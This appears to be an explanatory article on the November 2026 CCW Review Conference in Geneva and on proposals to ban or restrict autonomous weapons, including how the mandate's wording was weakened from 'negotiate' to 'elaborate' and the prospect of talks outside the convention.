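In a working paper for the September session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the law of war, asked for two rules that the draft lacked. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and the other would limit the rest to objects that are military "by nature", such as missile launchers. The second rule would exclude a school where soldiers are sleeping, because the school becomes a lawful target, if at all, only through their use of it, which a sensor may not be able to detect. The rule would not have protected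 the school at Minab, because people chose that target.

The ICRC does not want to ban every autonomous weapon, but in August it and the UN warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines targeting humans on their own (Fortune, 2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots would also ban any autonomous weapon that humans can't meaningfully control, and restrict others.

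### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail the final days and how the wording changed, though Løvold openly criticises both countries and works for an organisation that favours new law.

Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Its supporters made concessions as the talks went on, and the "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text still called for negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the references to negotiation and to prohibitions and restrictions, and within 90 minutes both were gone from the chair's text.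 States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

In diplomacy, "negotiating" a text usually implies that governments intend to adopt it, while "elaborating" one commits them to much less. The expert group now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding agreement was "still open", according to Anews. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

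Both descriptions are accurate. The new mandate goes further than the old one, which called only for a set of elements. But Russia or the United States can block a binding text in 2028, as either could in 2026.

Treaty supporters could negotiate outside the convention. Governments did this for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks in the same forum had stalled or produced weak rules. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. They would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons too, though it could still influence what US allies are willing to buy or do in joint operations. South Africa, which wants binding rules, warned in September that splitting the talks across several forums could deepen divisions. India also wanted to keep the talks in the convention, which it said brings together the major military powers and a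 wider membership.

A new forum could also choose a wider definition. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, mentioned "AI in the targeting cycle" when she criticised the result in November. To cover a language model that nominates targets, negotiators would have to write rules for the human review, such as what evidence an officer must be able to see before approving an attack. No draft made public so far contains such a rule for software that leaves the final decision to a person.
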